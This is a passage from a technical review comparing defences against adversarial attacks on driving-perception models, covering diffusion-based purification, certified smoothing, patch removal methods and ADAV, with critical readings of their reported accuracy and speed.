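Lee and Kim also designed a stronger defence, which adds and removes noise eight times in a row, using little noise in the early passes and more in the later ones. It repairs each image ten separate times and combines the resulting labels. They compared it with DiffPure and with hardened networks. Of the three datasets they used, SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street, is the closest to reading road signs.

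| Images (size of attack) | Hardened network: clean, attacked | DiffPure: clean, attacked | Eight passes: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 87.5%, 66.0% | 90.1%, 46.8% | 90.2%, 55.8% |
| SVHN (8/255) | 94.2%, 60.9% | 97.9%, 34.3% | 95.6%, 49.7% |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 63.9%, 39.1% | 71.5%, 38.7% | 70.7%, 42.2% |

Hardening was clearly more robust on the two sets of small images. On ImageNet, the two methods had similar robust accuracy, but purification was 7 to 8 points more accurate on clean images. The test favoured hardening because developers had trained those networks for the type of attack used, but it also favoured purification because the attacker could use only an approximate gradient against it.

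The eight-pass defence is especially hard to test. When Lee and Kim ran the defence with three or five passes, attacks that modelled only two or three of them worked better than attacks that modelled them all. As with DRIFT, this suggests that a stronger attack exists and that the eight-pass scores may be too high.

Purifying an image before giving it to a hardened network didn't help either. In Lee and Kim's test, this lowered one hardened network's robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%, and to 53.0% with more noise. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination improved robustness.

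Less powerful attackers had much less success. Under the query-based Square attack, the eight-pass defence kept 89.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than 1 percentage point below its clean accuracy. This is encouraging for cars with closed software. But Square wasn't designed for randomised defences, and an attacker could repeat each query and average the answers.

### Later attacks and how developers responded

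*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) attacked the intermediate noisy images as well as the final label. It recalculated the reverse process in segments to save memory, and lowered the robust accuracy of diffusion purifiers further than earlier attacks had. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu) corrected errors in earlier gradient calculations and criticised the practice of testing one random repair per image, since an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs only one repair to fail.

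A sticker on a sign gives the attacker a new attempt with every frame the car captures. If each repair failed independently 5% of the time, the car would mislabel the sign at least once in 99.8% of approaches lasting 120 frames. Taking a majority vote over several repairs of the same frame reduces the effect of isolated failures, though *DiffBreak* also reports an attack that defeats such voting. A tracker could do some of the voting across frames without extra repairs.

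Among developers of newer purifiers, Nguyen and colleagues accepted Lee and Kim's criticism of the adjoint method and shortened the reverse process enough to calculate its full gradient. Other papers still report plain PGD or AutoAttack results without explaining whether the gradient passed through the purifier, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

### Where the time goes

Each reverse step requires a pass through a large network and depends on the result of the previous step, so parallel hardware can't run them simultaneously. With a standard schedule of 1,000 steps, t* = 0.1 means 100 passes. Purification saves time by starting partway, since it needs noise for only 7.5 to 15% of the full schedule, according to *LightPure* (2024). But Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use.

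Nguyen and colleagues timed several methods on the same H100, a powerful GPU made for data centres, using images of 256 by 256 pixels:

| Method | Reverse steps | Time per image | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 s | 41 ms |
| Lee and Kim's method, one pass | 200 | 15.88 s | 79 ms |
| Lee and Kim's method, eight passes | 620 | 46.98 s | 76 ms |
| NADD | 29 | 1.08 s | 37 ms |

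The last column is calculated from the others. DiffPure's ImageNet accuracy was measured at t* = 0.15, or 150 steps on the standard schedule. At 41 ms each, these steps would take about 6.2 s rather than 4.13 s.

Researchers can cut purification time by using fewer steps, but larger steps follow the reverse path less accurately. In Lee and Kim's tests, reducing the number of steps generally lowered robust accuracy. A better numerical solver reduces the error of each step, so fewer steps are enough. Distillation reduces the number further by training a new network to cover most or all of the path in one pass.

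### NADD

NADD (Noise-Amplified Diffusion Defense) uses EDM, a newer type of diffusion model that needs far fewer steps. Nguyen and colleagues also wanted to add more noise than DiffPure without changing the content. For CIFAR-10, they set the noise to 16 on a scale where DiffPure's setting is about 0.34. For ImageNet, they set it to 2.

To keep the repaired image close to the input, they choose a target x̄ at a small random distance from it:

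x̄ = x′ + u, with κ_min < ‖u‖ < κ_max

The limits κ_min and κ_max define a ring around the input, 0.75 and 1.0 in the main experiments. Each reverse step then mixes the diffusion model's step with a step towards the target:

step = (1 − w) · model step + w · step to target

The minimum distance is meant to avoid reproducing the attack exactly, which was the problem with GDMP. The correction also has to stop before purification ends. When Nguyen and colleagues left it on throughout, the process reconstructed the attack and robust accuracy fell almost to zero. After the correction stops, the diffusion model finishes the repair alone, adding fresh random noise at each step.

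The formula for w raises some doubt about how much the extra noise contributes. With the published ImageNet settings, w is about 0.95 or higher, so a single corrected step moves the image most of the way back to the input. Little of the added noise should survive a few such steps. This would explain why clean accuracy stayed steady as the noise increased, but not why robust accuracy rose. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the noise misleads white-box attacks. If so, part of the gain in robust accuracy may depend on how well the attacker handles randomness.

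On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, NADD reached 76.2% clean accuracy and 44.2% robust accuracy against AutoAttack with changes of up to 4/255. The clean score is close to what a standard ResNet-50 achieves without a defence, so the loss L may be very small, but the paper doesn't report the undefended classifier's accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues call NADD's 44.2% on ImageNet a record, about 2 points above Lee and Kim's 42.2%. But Lee and Kim obtained their figure with PGD and EOT, the stronger test for this type of defence. On CIFAR-10, where Nguyen and colleagues report both attacks, NADD scored 71.1% under AutoAttack and 59.5% under PGD with EOT. A similar gap on ImageNet would put NADD well below the older methods. The robust ImageNet score also comes from 512 images, so its margin of error is about 4 points either way, more than the claimed improvement.

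The CIFAR-10 result under PGD is a fairer comparison. NADD scored 59.5%, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure and 55.8% for the eight-pass method, with about the same clean accuracy. The hardened networks still did better, at 65 to 66%.

The size of the speedup also depends on the baseline. The paper reports a 47-fold improvement, but 46.98 s divided by 1.08 s is about 43, and NADD is only about 4 times as fast as DiffPure. An appendix lists 2.5 s for 20 "diffusion time steps" on ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with 1.08 s for 29 steps unless the two tables count steps differently.

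NADD takes 1.08 s to repair an image, and a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 32 m in that time. That is too slow for pedestrians, but in the earlier example of the stickered stop sign, a car travelling at 15 m/s had 1.5 s before it had to brake. NADD could just meet that limit if the car had an H100 and little other delay, and if a detector cropped the image to the sign before purification. The crop is needed because a full-HD frame has about 32 times as many pixels as the images in this test.

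### DBLP and distilled purifiers

Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, used a consistency model. This is a network f that takes an image at any point on the reverse path and returns the path's clean end directly. It has to give the same answer everywhere on the path:

f(x_t, t) = f(x_s, s) for any two times t and s

During distillation, an existing diffusion model supplies neighbouring points on a denoising path, and the new network learns to produce matching outputs at those points. After training, a few passes through the network can replace the full chain of steps. DBLP also reduces the computation in each pass by working on a compressed code of the image, produced by an autoencoder.

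An ordinary consistency model would return to the start of the path, and for an attacked image the start includes the attack. Huang and colleagues therefore changed the path used in training. If z′_t is the noisy code of the attacked image and δ the attack, the training path is

z̃_t = z′_t − k_t · δ

where k_t falls from 1 at the clean end to 0 at the noisiest point. The path begins with the full attack and ends without it. The defender needs to know δ only during training.

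Using fewer steps tends to lose detail, so DBLP also gives the network a map of the image's edges. It makes the map by detecting edges in several blurred copies of the image and combining the results. Because these copies come from the attacked image, the map could be a disadvantage on the road. Black and white stickers have strong outlines, and the map may lead the network to preserve them.

DBLP takes about 0.2 s per image. In a separate test of solvers, Huang and colleagues measured 0.23 s with their own and 0.27 s with a standard one. They also report about 0.8 s for OSCP, an earlier distilled purifier. They describe 0.2 s as a step towards real-time use but don't name the processor. DBLP would take longer than the time left after Apollo's average delay when a car cuts in closely or a road user emerges from behind an obstruction, but it would fit within the time left in the two situations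 in which a car ahead brakes.

With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, DBLP lowered clean accuracy from 80.6% to 78.2% but raised accuracy under PGD from almost zero to 75.6%. It would therefore raise overall accuracy if more than about 3% of images were attacked this way (the break-even share). Under AutoAttack, accuracy with DBLP was 74.8%.

There are several reasons to doubt that an adaptive attacker would do so badly. The paper doesn't state that the attacks calculated gradients through the purifier, and it doesn't mention EOT for its own results. Doubling the permitted change to 8/255 lowered robust accuracy by only 1.4 points, although it should help an effective attack considerably. The network had also trained on PGD attacks against the same ResNet-50 that Huang and colleagues used in the main test.

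Another test used Diff-PGD, an attack that uses a diffusion model to make its images look natural. With changes of up to 8/255, DBLP kept 63.0% accuracy on ResNet-50 and 38.2% on a transformer, while DiffPure kept 53.8% on ResNet-50. Lee and Kim had reduced DiffPure to 38.7% with half the permitted change. Diff-PGD therefore seems much weaker than their attack, and DBLP's 63.0% probably overstates its robustness as well. On CIFAR-10, DBLP's accuracy fell from 94.8% on clean images to 58.4% under a max-norm attack.

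DBLP would be easier to test with direct gradients than DiffPure, because its few passes fit in memory, and this makes an independent evaluation practical. DBLP may also be easier to break, since distillation removes the long random process that made DiffPure difficult to attack.

### Comparing speed and accuracy

The table collects the ImageNet results with a ResNet-50 and changes of up to 4/255. DiffPure appears twice because two papers timed it.

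| Method | Image size | Processor | Time per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, timed for NADD | 256 × 256 | H100 | 4.13 s | 71.5% | 38.7% | PGD with EOT |
| Eight-pass purification | 256 × 256 | H100 | 46.98 s | 70.7% | 42.2% | PGD with EOT |
| NADD | 256 × 256 | H100 | 1.08 s | 76.2% | 44.2% | AutoAttack |
| DiffPure, timed for DBLP | not stated | not stated | about 53 s | 68.2% | 42.9% | PGD |
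| OSCP | not stated | not stated | about 0.8 s | 77.6% | 73.9% | PGD |
| DBLP | not stated | not stated | about 0.2 s | 78.2% | 75.6% | PGD |

The reported times for DiffPure differ by a factor of 13, and Guesmi and Shafique give another range, 5.5 to 17 s. The processor, the number of steps and the image size can all affect these times, so the figures of 0.2 s for DBLP and 1.08 s for NADD don't show that DBLP is five times as fast. If the DBLP timings came from a slower processor, as the 53 s for DiffPure suggests, DBLP's real advantage could be much larger.

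The robust scores are also hard to compare, because the rise from about 44% to about 75% coincides with a change from attacks designed for random purifiers to plain PGD.

### Denoised smoothing

Denoised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee of robustness, so the result doesn't depend on how strong the test attack was. Salman and colleagues introduced the method in 2020, and *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser.

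The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, cleans every copy with one pass of the denoiser, and takes the classifier's most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label has a probability of at least p_A, and every other label has a probability of at most p_B. The winning label then stays the same for every perturbation whose length is below

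R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The length is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.25 and 98% of noisy copies are classified as "Stop", the certified radius R is about 0.51. No attacker can change the majority label within that radius, however much they know about the defence. But a certified label can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of images whose label is correct and certified. Carlini and colleagues reached 71% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

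Certification needs many passes because p_A is not known exactly, so the software has to estimate a lower limit for it from a sample of noisy copies. Even if the classifier labels all ten copies in a sample "Stop", the limit at 99.9% confidence is only about 50%, and the certified radius is practically zero. If it labels 100 out of 100 copies "Stop", the limit rises to 93% and the radius to 0.38. With 1,000 out of 1,000, they reach 99.3% and 0.62. Any disagreement among the labels lowers these values.

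One NADD step takes about 37 ms on an H100. If each denoising pass took that long, processing 100 copies one after another would take 3.7 s. The copies are independent, so a GPU can process many of them together, but they still require 100 times the computation of one copy. Developers could calculate certificates for test images in advance, but each certificate covers only one image and its close neighbours, so a car would need a new one for every frame that needs certifying.

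The guaranteed radius is also small compared with the attacks in the other tests. Within a radius of 0.5, an attacker who changes all 150,000 values of an image equally can alter each by only about a third of one brightness level. Changing a single pixel from black to white moves the image by 1.7, so the guarantee doesn't cover a sticker that changes even one pixel this much.

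## Experiments on recorded driving video

Unlike separate photographs, recorded driving video lets researchers check estimates such as the distance to the car ahead and test defences that compare each frame with earlier ones. As with streaming evaluation, the results measure perception rather than driving.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested corrections on Supercombo, a neural network that runs in real cars. It is the main network of openpilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system. Among other tasks, Supercombo estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images. Chen and colleagues ran it on recordings of ordinary commutes. They also tested the detector YOLOv8 on stop signs, but only on still images.

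### The distance to the car ahead

The attacks changed only the part of each frame that showed the car ahead. They included FGSM and Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Another, CAP-Attack, carries its altered pixels over from one frame to the next and shifts them as the car ahead moves. For comparison, Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise, which is not aimed at the model.

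Each error is relative to the model's own estimate on the clean frame, so an error of zero means the attack had no effect, even if the estimate was wrong. A positive error makes the car ahead seem farther away, so the vehicle may brake too late. Under the Auto-PGD attack, cars within 20 m seemed 34.45 m farther away on average.

The table shows average errors in metres, grouped by the distance to the car ahead. Randomisation here means random resizing, padding or added noise. DiffPIR is a repair method based on a diffusion model.

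| Alteration | Correction | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | None | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |
| Auto-PGD | Median filter | 25.57 | 6.65 | 1.37 | 2.20 |
| Auto-PGD | Bit-depth reduction | 28.87 | 7.89 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Auto-PGD | Randomisation | 5.04 | −0.20 | −11.56 | −21.25 |
| Auto-PGD | DiffPIR | 4.98 | −1.05 | −3.90 | −3.77 |
| Random noise | None | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
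| Random noise | Median filter | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.89 | −1.89 |
| Random noise | Bit-depth reduction | 1.66 | −0.53 | −2.33 | −2.57 |
| Random noise | Randomisation | 4.51 | −0.21 | −11.44 | −24.18 |
| Random noise | DiffPIR | −1.06 | −1.33 | −4.32 | −5.27 |

Chen and colleagues did not report results for corrected clean frames. The rows with random noise are the nearest substitute, because the noise alone changed the average estimate by at most 0.30 m. By that measure, randomisation would do serious harm in ordinary driving, since it made cars 60 to 80 m away seem 24 m closer. A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s, 70 m behind another car, would act as if the gap were 46 m and might brake unnecessarily.

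Randomisation produced almost the same errors under Auto-PGD as under random noise, and similar errors under FGSM and CAP-Attack. It therefore removed most of the attacks' effect, but also much of the information about distance. If the cars in each group were at the middle of their range, randomisation under random noise turned distances of 10, 30, 50 and 70 m into estimates of about 15, 30, 39 and 46 m. The small error between 20 and 40 m may only mean that the estimates cluster around that distance. Errors in opposite directions also cancel in the averages, so individual estimates could be much worse than these figures.

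Chen and colleagues attribute the long-range errors to how few pixels a distant car occupies. Resizing probably also contributes, because a car's apparent size is a clue to its distance. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) raised a similar objection for networks that output a steering angle in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*. A rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but rotating a road image changes the correct steering angle. Corrections from still-image research can therefore fail on driving tasks even when there is no attack.

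The break-even rule also applies to these errors if the score is the size of the average error and frames with random noise stand in for clean frames. Within 20 m, randomisation is worthwhile if more than about 13% of frames are under attack. Beyond 40 m it is never worthwhile, because it made the error under Auto-PGD larger. A system might therefore apply randomisation only when the car ahead is close. It couldn't rely on the camera's distance estimate to decide, and a radar measurement would be better. Under Auto-PGD, a car 15 m away would appear to be about 50 m away, so a system using the camera's estimate would leave randomisation off.

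### Repair with DiffPIR

*Denoising Diffusion Models for Plug-and-Play Image Restoration*, which introduced DiffPIR in 2023, was about ordinary image damage such as blur and missing areas, and its experiments used faces and ImageNet photographs. *Denoising Diffusion Models for Plug-and-Play Image Restoration* (2023) describes two alternating steps. First, a diffusion model predicts a clean image x₀ from a noisy version of the input. The method then looks for an image x that is close to this prediction and also consistent with the damaged input x′:

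minimise ‖x′ − H(x)‖² + ρ·‖x − x₀‖² over x

H describes the damage, for example a known blur, and ρ sets how much weight the prediction gets. The method then adds noise to the result and repeats both steps at a lower noise level.

An adversarial perturbation isn't a known kind of damage. If H simply leaves the image unchanged, the solution is a weighted average of the two images:

x = (x′ + ρ·x₀) / (1 + ρ)

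With ρ = 3, for example, a quarter of each pixel's value comes from the attacked image. This preserves the scene but can also preserve some of the attack. GDMP has a similar step that pulls the image towards the input, and Lee and Kim found that this step weakened the defence against an adaptive attacker. Chen and colleagues did not test an attack that takes DiffPIR into account.

DiffPIR was the best correction overall against the oblivious attacks. Within 20 m it matched randomisation under Auto-PGD, but it left larger errors than randomisation under FGSM (6.60 m vs 4.62 m) and CAP-Attack (8.42 m vs 4.73 m). Beyond 40 m it did much less damage than randomisation. By the same break-even calculation for Auto-PGD, DiffPIR is worthwhile within 20 m if more than about 2.5% of frames are attacked, and between 60 and 80 m if more than about 52% are.

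The main obstacle to using DiffPIR is its speed. It took one to two seconds per image, while the filters took about 20 ms on average (Chen and colleagues don't name the processor). If the gap to the car ahead is closing at 5 m/s, it shrinks by 5 to 10 m during the repair. The error left after the repair was 4.98 m, so the delay could double the total error. Chen and colleagues call the delay unacceptable and suggest optimising DiffPIR for real-time use.

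### Stop signs in the same study

For stop signs, Chen and colleagues replaced CAP-Attack with RP₂, the algorithm Eykholt and colleagues used to design their stickers. The table gives the detector's mAP. The last row gives the results for a detector hardened on a mixture of all four alterations.

| Defence | Random noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP₂ stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.951 | 0.890 |
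| Median filter | 0.946 | 0.855 | 0.988 | 0.895 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.702 | 0.740 | 0.938 | 0.890 |
| Randomisation | 0.830 | 0.756 | 0.934 | 0.874 |
| DiffPIR | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.995 | 0.937 |
| Adversarial training | 0.906 | 0.886 | 0.879 | 0.820 |

The simple filters did almost nothing to counter the stickers. Bit-depth reduction left the mAP unchanged, as expected for stickers that are mostly black and white. DiffPIR recovered about half of the lost mAP, assuming the detector's clean mAP was around 0.99, as it was for other versions that Chen and colleagues trained.

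The attack results in this part of the study are hard to interpret. Random noise did far more damage than Auto-PGD, although Auto-PGD searches for the most harmful change. Either the noise was much stronger or the search worked badly. The detector also looked only for stop signs, so an attacker could make it miss a sign but not report a speed limit. The noise lowered the mAP to 0.705, so the noise column can't serve as a clean baseline here, and the study doesn't show how much any correction lowers accuracy on clean stop signs.

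### Retraining the two models

Chen and colleagues also trained both models on attacked images, a defence that adds no delay during driving. For distance, this worked about as well as the best corrections. Under Auto-PGD, a version of Supercombo trained on a mixture of attacks had an average error of 5.84 m within 20 m and errors of 1.5 to 3.4 m at longer range. The estimates of a version trained only on Auto-PGD images shifted by at most 0.10 m on average under random noise, so this version probably lost little accuracy on clean frames.

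Under random noise, the version trained on the mixture made cars 60 to 80 m away seem 43.04 m closer, which doesn't fit the other results. The same model's error at that distance was at most 1.47 m under the three deliberate attacks, so a general loss of long-range accuracy can't explain the larger error, although Chen and colleagues conclude that the training improved short-range estimates and worsened long-range ones. The model may have a specific weakness to random noise, or the figure may be a mistake.

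Hardening worked less well against the stickers. All four hardened detectors tested on RP₂ images had a lower mAP than the original detector, although they found a slightly larger share of the signs. Training on RP₂ images alone reduced the mAP under FGSM from 0.727 to 0.408. Contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent different versions of the same image similarly, worked better against the stickers, raising the mAP to between 0.90 and 0.93 while keeping it at about 0.99 on clean images.

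These comparisons favour hardening because Chen and colleagues seem to have computed the attacks once, on the original models. An attacker with access to a hardened model would compute new ones. Training on random noise alone cut the Auto-PGD error within 20 m from 34.45 to 7.43 m, which suggests that almost any retraining disrupts an attack prepared for the old model. Chen and colleagues also split the attacked frames randomly between training and testing. The full set of 9,600 frames is only five to eight minutes of video at 20 to 30 frames a second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the hardened models may have trained on close copies of the test frames.

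Deng, Zheng and colleagues found less benefit from hardening in their 2020 study of steering networks. They tested five attacks on three networks with recorded road images, and counted an attack as successful if it changed the steering output by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. Four of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and adversarial training hardly reduced their success rate. When the attacker computed the perturbation on a different network, the average success rate was about 4%, so keeping the network secret protected it more than adversarial training did.

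They also adapted feature squeezing, the detector that compares a network's outputs on an original and a simplified image. At the best setting, it detected 78% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of clean frames, or 90 a minute at 30 frames a second. A more sensitive setting caught nearly all attacks but flagged 40% of clean frames. If feature squeezing were used to select frames for a slow repair method such as DiffPIR, even the best setting would flag more frames than the system could repair.

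### Finding a patch and removing it

The corrections that Chen and colleagues tested process the whole image. A printed patch affects only one region, so a defence can instead try to locate that region and cover it with a plain colour, smooth it or repaint it, leaving the rest of the frame unchanged. Altering only the patch's pixels loses no information about the scene, because the patch already hid whatever was beneath it, but altering the wrong pixels may hide a pedestrian.

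The methods differ mainly in how they find the patch. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) looks for areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they do in many optimised patches. It measures the strength g of these differences on a scale from 0 to 1 and darkens the pixels in suspicious areas:

x̂ = x · (1 − λg)

A larger λ removes more of the pattern. This also affects lettering, fences and foliage, which have sharp differences of their own.

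*Segment and Complete* (2021), or SAC, trains a network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. A second step fills gaps in the marked area by looking for a complete patch shape that nearly matches it. If the number of wrongly marked pixels is below a set limit, this step is guaranteed to cover the whole patch.

*Jedi* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values in a small window are. A plain wall has low entropy, and an optimised patch usually has high entropy. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a version of Jedi adapted for detection. This version maps the entropy, keeps the areas above a threshold based on clean images, passes the map through an autoencoder, and repaints the marked region from its surroundings. It reports an attack if the classifier's label changes after the repainting.

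*PAD* (2024) needs no training on patches. It looks for regions whose content is largely unrelated to their surroundings and whose image quality differs from the rest of the image. NutNet (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, 2024) uses a generative model to find regions that don't resemble ordinary image data, then masks them.

Each of these papers reports good results with its own patches and settings. Tarchoun and colleagues, for example, report that Jedi recovered up to 94% of successful attacks, compared with 75% for local gradient smoothing. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested the methods under the same conditions, with 94 patches and 11 detectors. The patches hid pedestrians in still images of 416 by 416 pixels, and the attacker did not take the defence into account. The scores are average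 precision for pedestrians, from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Average score | Lowest score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | not stated | – |
| Local gradient smoothing | 0.716 | 0.296 | 832 ms |
| SAC | 0.609 | 0.206 | 44 ms |
| Jedi | 0.589 | 0.190 | 3,419 ms |
| PAD | 0.761 | 0.410 | about 30 s |
| NutNet | 0.765 | 0.558 | 71 ms |

Jedi did worse than local gradient smoothing in this comparison, although it did better in its own paper. NutNet had the highest scores and was one of the fastest methods. Lin and colleagues report that NutNet adds only 8% to a detector's running time, which would be about 1.3 ms for a detector that takes 16 ms. The 71 ms in the table may include the detector's running time or result from a less efficient implementation.

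NAPGuard marked the patch's exact pixels most accurately, but it protected the detector slightly less well than NutNet, which was only average at marking them. Locating patches accurately therefore doesn't guarantee good detection afterwards.

The methods also had trouble with patches designed to look natural, such as a picture of a dog. These attacks were much weaker, and pedestrian scores stayed above 0.71 without any defence, but SAC barely improved them. Zheng and colleagues found that such patches contain about as much fine detail as ordinary ones and differ mainly in their overall appearance. When they retrained SAC on a more varied set of patches, its score against one unfamiliar type rose from 0.04 to 0.71. So how well a trained patch finder works depends heavily on the patches in its training data.

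### Adaptive attacks and driving images

*Segment and Complete* claims that SAC withstands strong adaptive attacks and does not reduce performance on clean images, but Zheng and colleagues found that an adaptive attacker could easily bypass it. Local gradient smoothing was also vulnerable, because an attacker can optimize the patch to be smooth as well. Jedi was more robust because low-entropy patches are less effective attacks.

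PAD's score hardly changed under adaptive attack. Zheng and colleagues explain that PAD's large segmentation model makes useful gradients difficult to compute. A better approximation of the gradients can overcome this, as it did for the filters that Athalye and colleagues broke, so PAD's score may have held up only because the attack was weak.

PAD also did poorly on road scenes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested it on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, and on four driving datasets:

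| Images | Attack success without PAD | Attack success with PAD |
|---|---|---|
| INRIA (pedestrian photographs) | 23.25% | 18.02% |
| KITTI (driving) | 38.37% | 50.68% |
| BDD100K (driving) | 60.04% | 57.32% |
| nuImages (driving) | 54.44% | 48.05% |
| A2D2 (driving) | 43.12% | 48.40% |

On two of the four driving datasets, PAD made the attack more successful. In these larger images, it often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and it sometimes masked buildings behind pedestrians instead. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that PAD mistook people for patches in photographs of printed patches. Scores on small pedestrian photographs therefore don't reliably predict how well a patch finder will perform in a car.

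Existing patch defences often lose accuracy on clean images or run too slowly for real-time detection, according to *AntiStyler*, a newer defence that masks pixels whose visual style looks random.

### PatchCURE and the price of a guarantee

A defence can limit how much of the network any patch can influence instead of searching for the patch. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines two ways of doing this.

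The first limits each feature's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it. If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field r pixels wide, and neighbouring features s pixels apart, the patch can affect at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 32-pixel patch, a 17-pixel receptive field and a spacing of 8 pixels, that is 6 features. The network runs only once, so this is fast, but features that cover such small areas recognise objects less accurately.

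The second way covers part of the image with a mask and runs an ordinary classifier on the rest. PatchCleanser, an earlier defence, repeats this with masks in many positions. On a clean image, the classifier usually gives the same label every time. On an attacked image, the label changes when a mask hides the patch, and a second round of masks checks whether the new label is reliable. This method preserves accuracy but runs the classifier many times.

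PatchCURE runs the first layers of the network, which have small receptive fields, only once. It then applies the masks to the resulting features, so only the remaining layers run many times. Developers choose the layer at which masking starts, and the defence gets faster as more layers run only once.

Xiang and colleagues tested a transformer with 12 main layers on ImageNet. The certified accuracy here holds for any attack with one square patch covering up to 2% of the image. The last two columns are calculated from the others. The break-even share assumes the attack always succeeds against the undefended network.

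| Layers that run only once | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second | Average time per image | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 | 5.2 ms | – |
| 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 | 5.3 ms | 11% |
| 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 | 17 ms | 7% |
| 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 | 29 ms | 4% |
| 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 | 51 ms | 3% |
| 0, with finer masks | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 | 500 ms | 2% |

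The fastest version adds almost no time but loses 5.4 points on clean images, while the slowest loses only 1.2 points but takes about 95 times as long. This defence shows the trade-off between speed, clean accuracy and robustness more clearly than any other in this section, and its certified figures also hold against adaptive attackers. The times are averages over batches of four images, so a single camera frame could take longer than the listed time.

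PatchCURE's guarantee covers only one patch, and the defender has to estimate its size and shape in advance. The stickered stop sign has several stickers, which would cover more than 2% of an image cropped to the sign. On the SVHN house-number photographs, the version with six single-run layers certified only 33.8% of images, although its clean accuracy was 95.7%. PatchCURE also only classifies images and doesn't locate objects in a scene.

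Certified defences for detectors are less advanced. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) runs a detector on many masked copies of the image, some of which hide the patch completely, and combines the results. The paper reports that an earlier method, DetectorGuard, could certify only about 10% of the objects in MS-COCO, even when the patch covered 1% of the image and was far from the object. In Zheng and colleagues' tests against one patch on a YOLOv3 detector, ObjectSeeker scored 0.69 and NutNet scored 0.87. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also grows exponentially with the number of patches.

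### How ADAV uses earlier frames

All of these patch defences treat each image separately. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) introduces ADAV (Adversarial Defense for Autonomous Vehicles), which uses the fact that a road scene changes little in half a second. ADAV targets patches that make a detector miss most or all of the objects in view.

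ADAV starts with a gate. The detector, YOLOv5s, produces 25,200 candidate boxes for every frame before it discards the weak ones. ADAV compares these raw outputs with the outputs from 0.5 seconds earlier and calculates the mean squared difference D:

D = average of (current output − earlier output)²

D averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 6.2) between two clean frames, and 46.9 (standard deviation 4.7) when a patch had appeared since the first frame. ADAV accepts a frame unchanged if D is below a threshold.

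If D is above the threshold, ADAV looks for the pixels responsible. It calculates the gradient of D with respect to each pixel, which gives a saliency map of the pixels that contributed most to the change. It then adds up the gradients in overlapping squares of 20 by 20 pixels to give each square a suspicion score, and masks every square whose score exceeds

n = median score + λ · interquartile range

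The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the scores. For instance, with a median of 10, an interquartile range of 4 and a λ of 5, ADAV would mask squares that score above 30. Because the threshold adapts to each frame, a lighting change that affects the whole image shouldn't produce outliers. ADAV paints the masked squares a neutral colour and runs the detector again.

The repaired output then goes into a queue and serves as the reference for the frame half a second later. To start the queue, ADAV assumes that the first half second of video is clean.

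### ADAV's results

Mu took 100 clean driving videos from BDD100K and made an attacked copy of each, for a total of 133 minutes. The table shows the results on a T4, a data-centre GPU. The times include running the detector and are converted from frames per second. A universal defence frame is a fixed border of pixels, computed in advance to counteract patches.

| Defence | mAP, attacked | mAP, clean | Frames per second, attacked / clean | Time per frame, attacked / clean | Break-even share |
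|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.46 | 63 / 63 | 16 / 16 ms | – |
| Local gradient smoothing | 0.30 | 0.38 | 35 / 35 | 29 / 29 ms | 0.50 |
| JPEG compression | 0.23 | 0.41 | 8 / 8 | 125 / 125 ms | 0.83 |
| Universal defence frame | 0.20 | 0.43 | 62 / 63 | 16 / 16 ms | never worthwhile |
| ADAV | 0.36 | 0.44 | 20 / 56 | 50 / 18 ms | 0.13 |

ADAV recovered more than half of the accuracy that the attack had removed and lost the least accuracy on clean video. By the break-even rule, it improves overall accuracy if more than about 13% of frames are under attack. The break-even share is half of all frames for local gradient smoothing and five-sixths for JPEG compression. Because the mAP values are rounded to two decimals, ADAV's true break-even share could be from about 6% to 19%.

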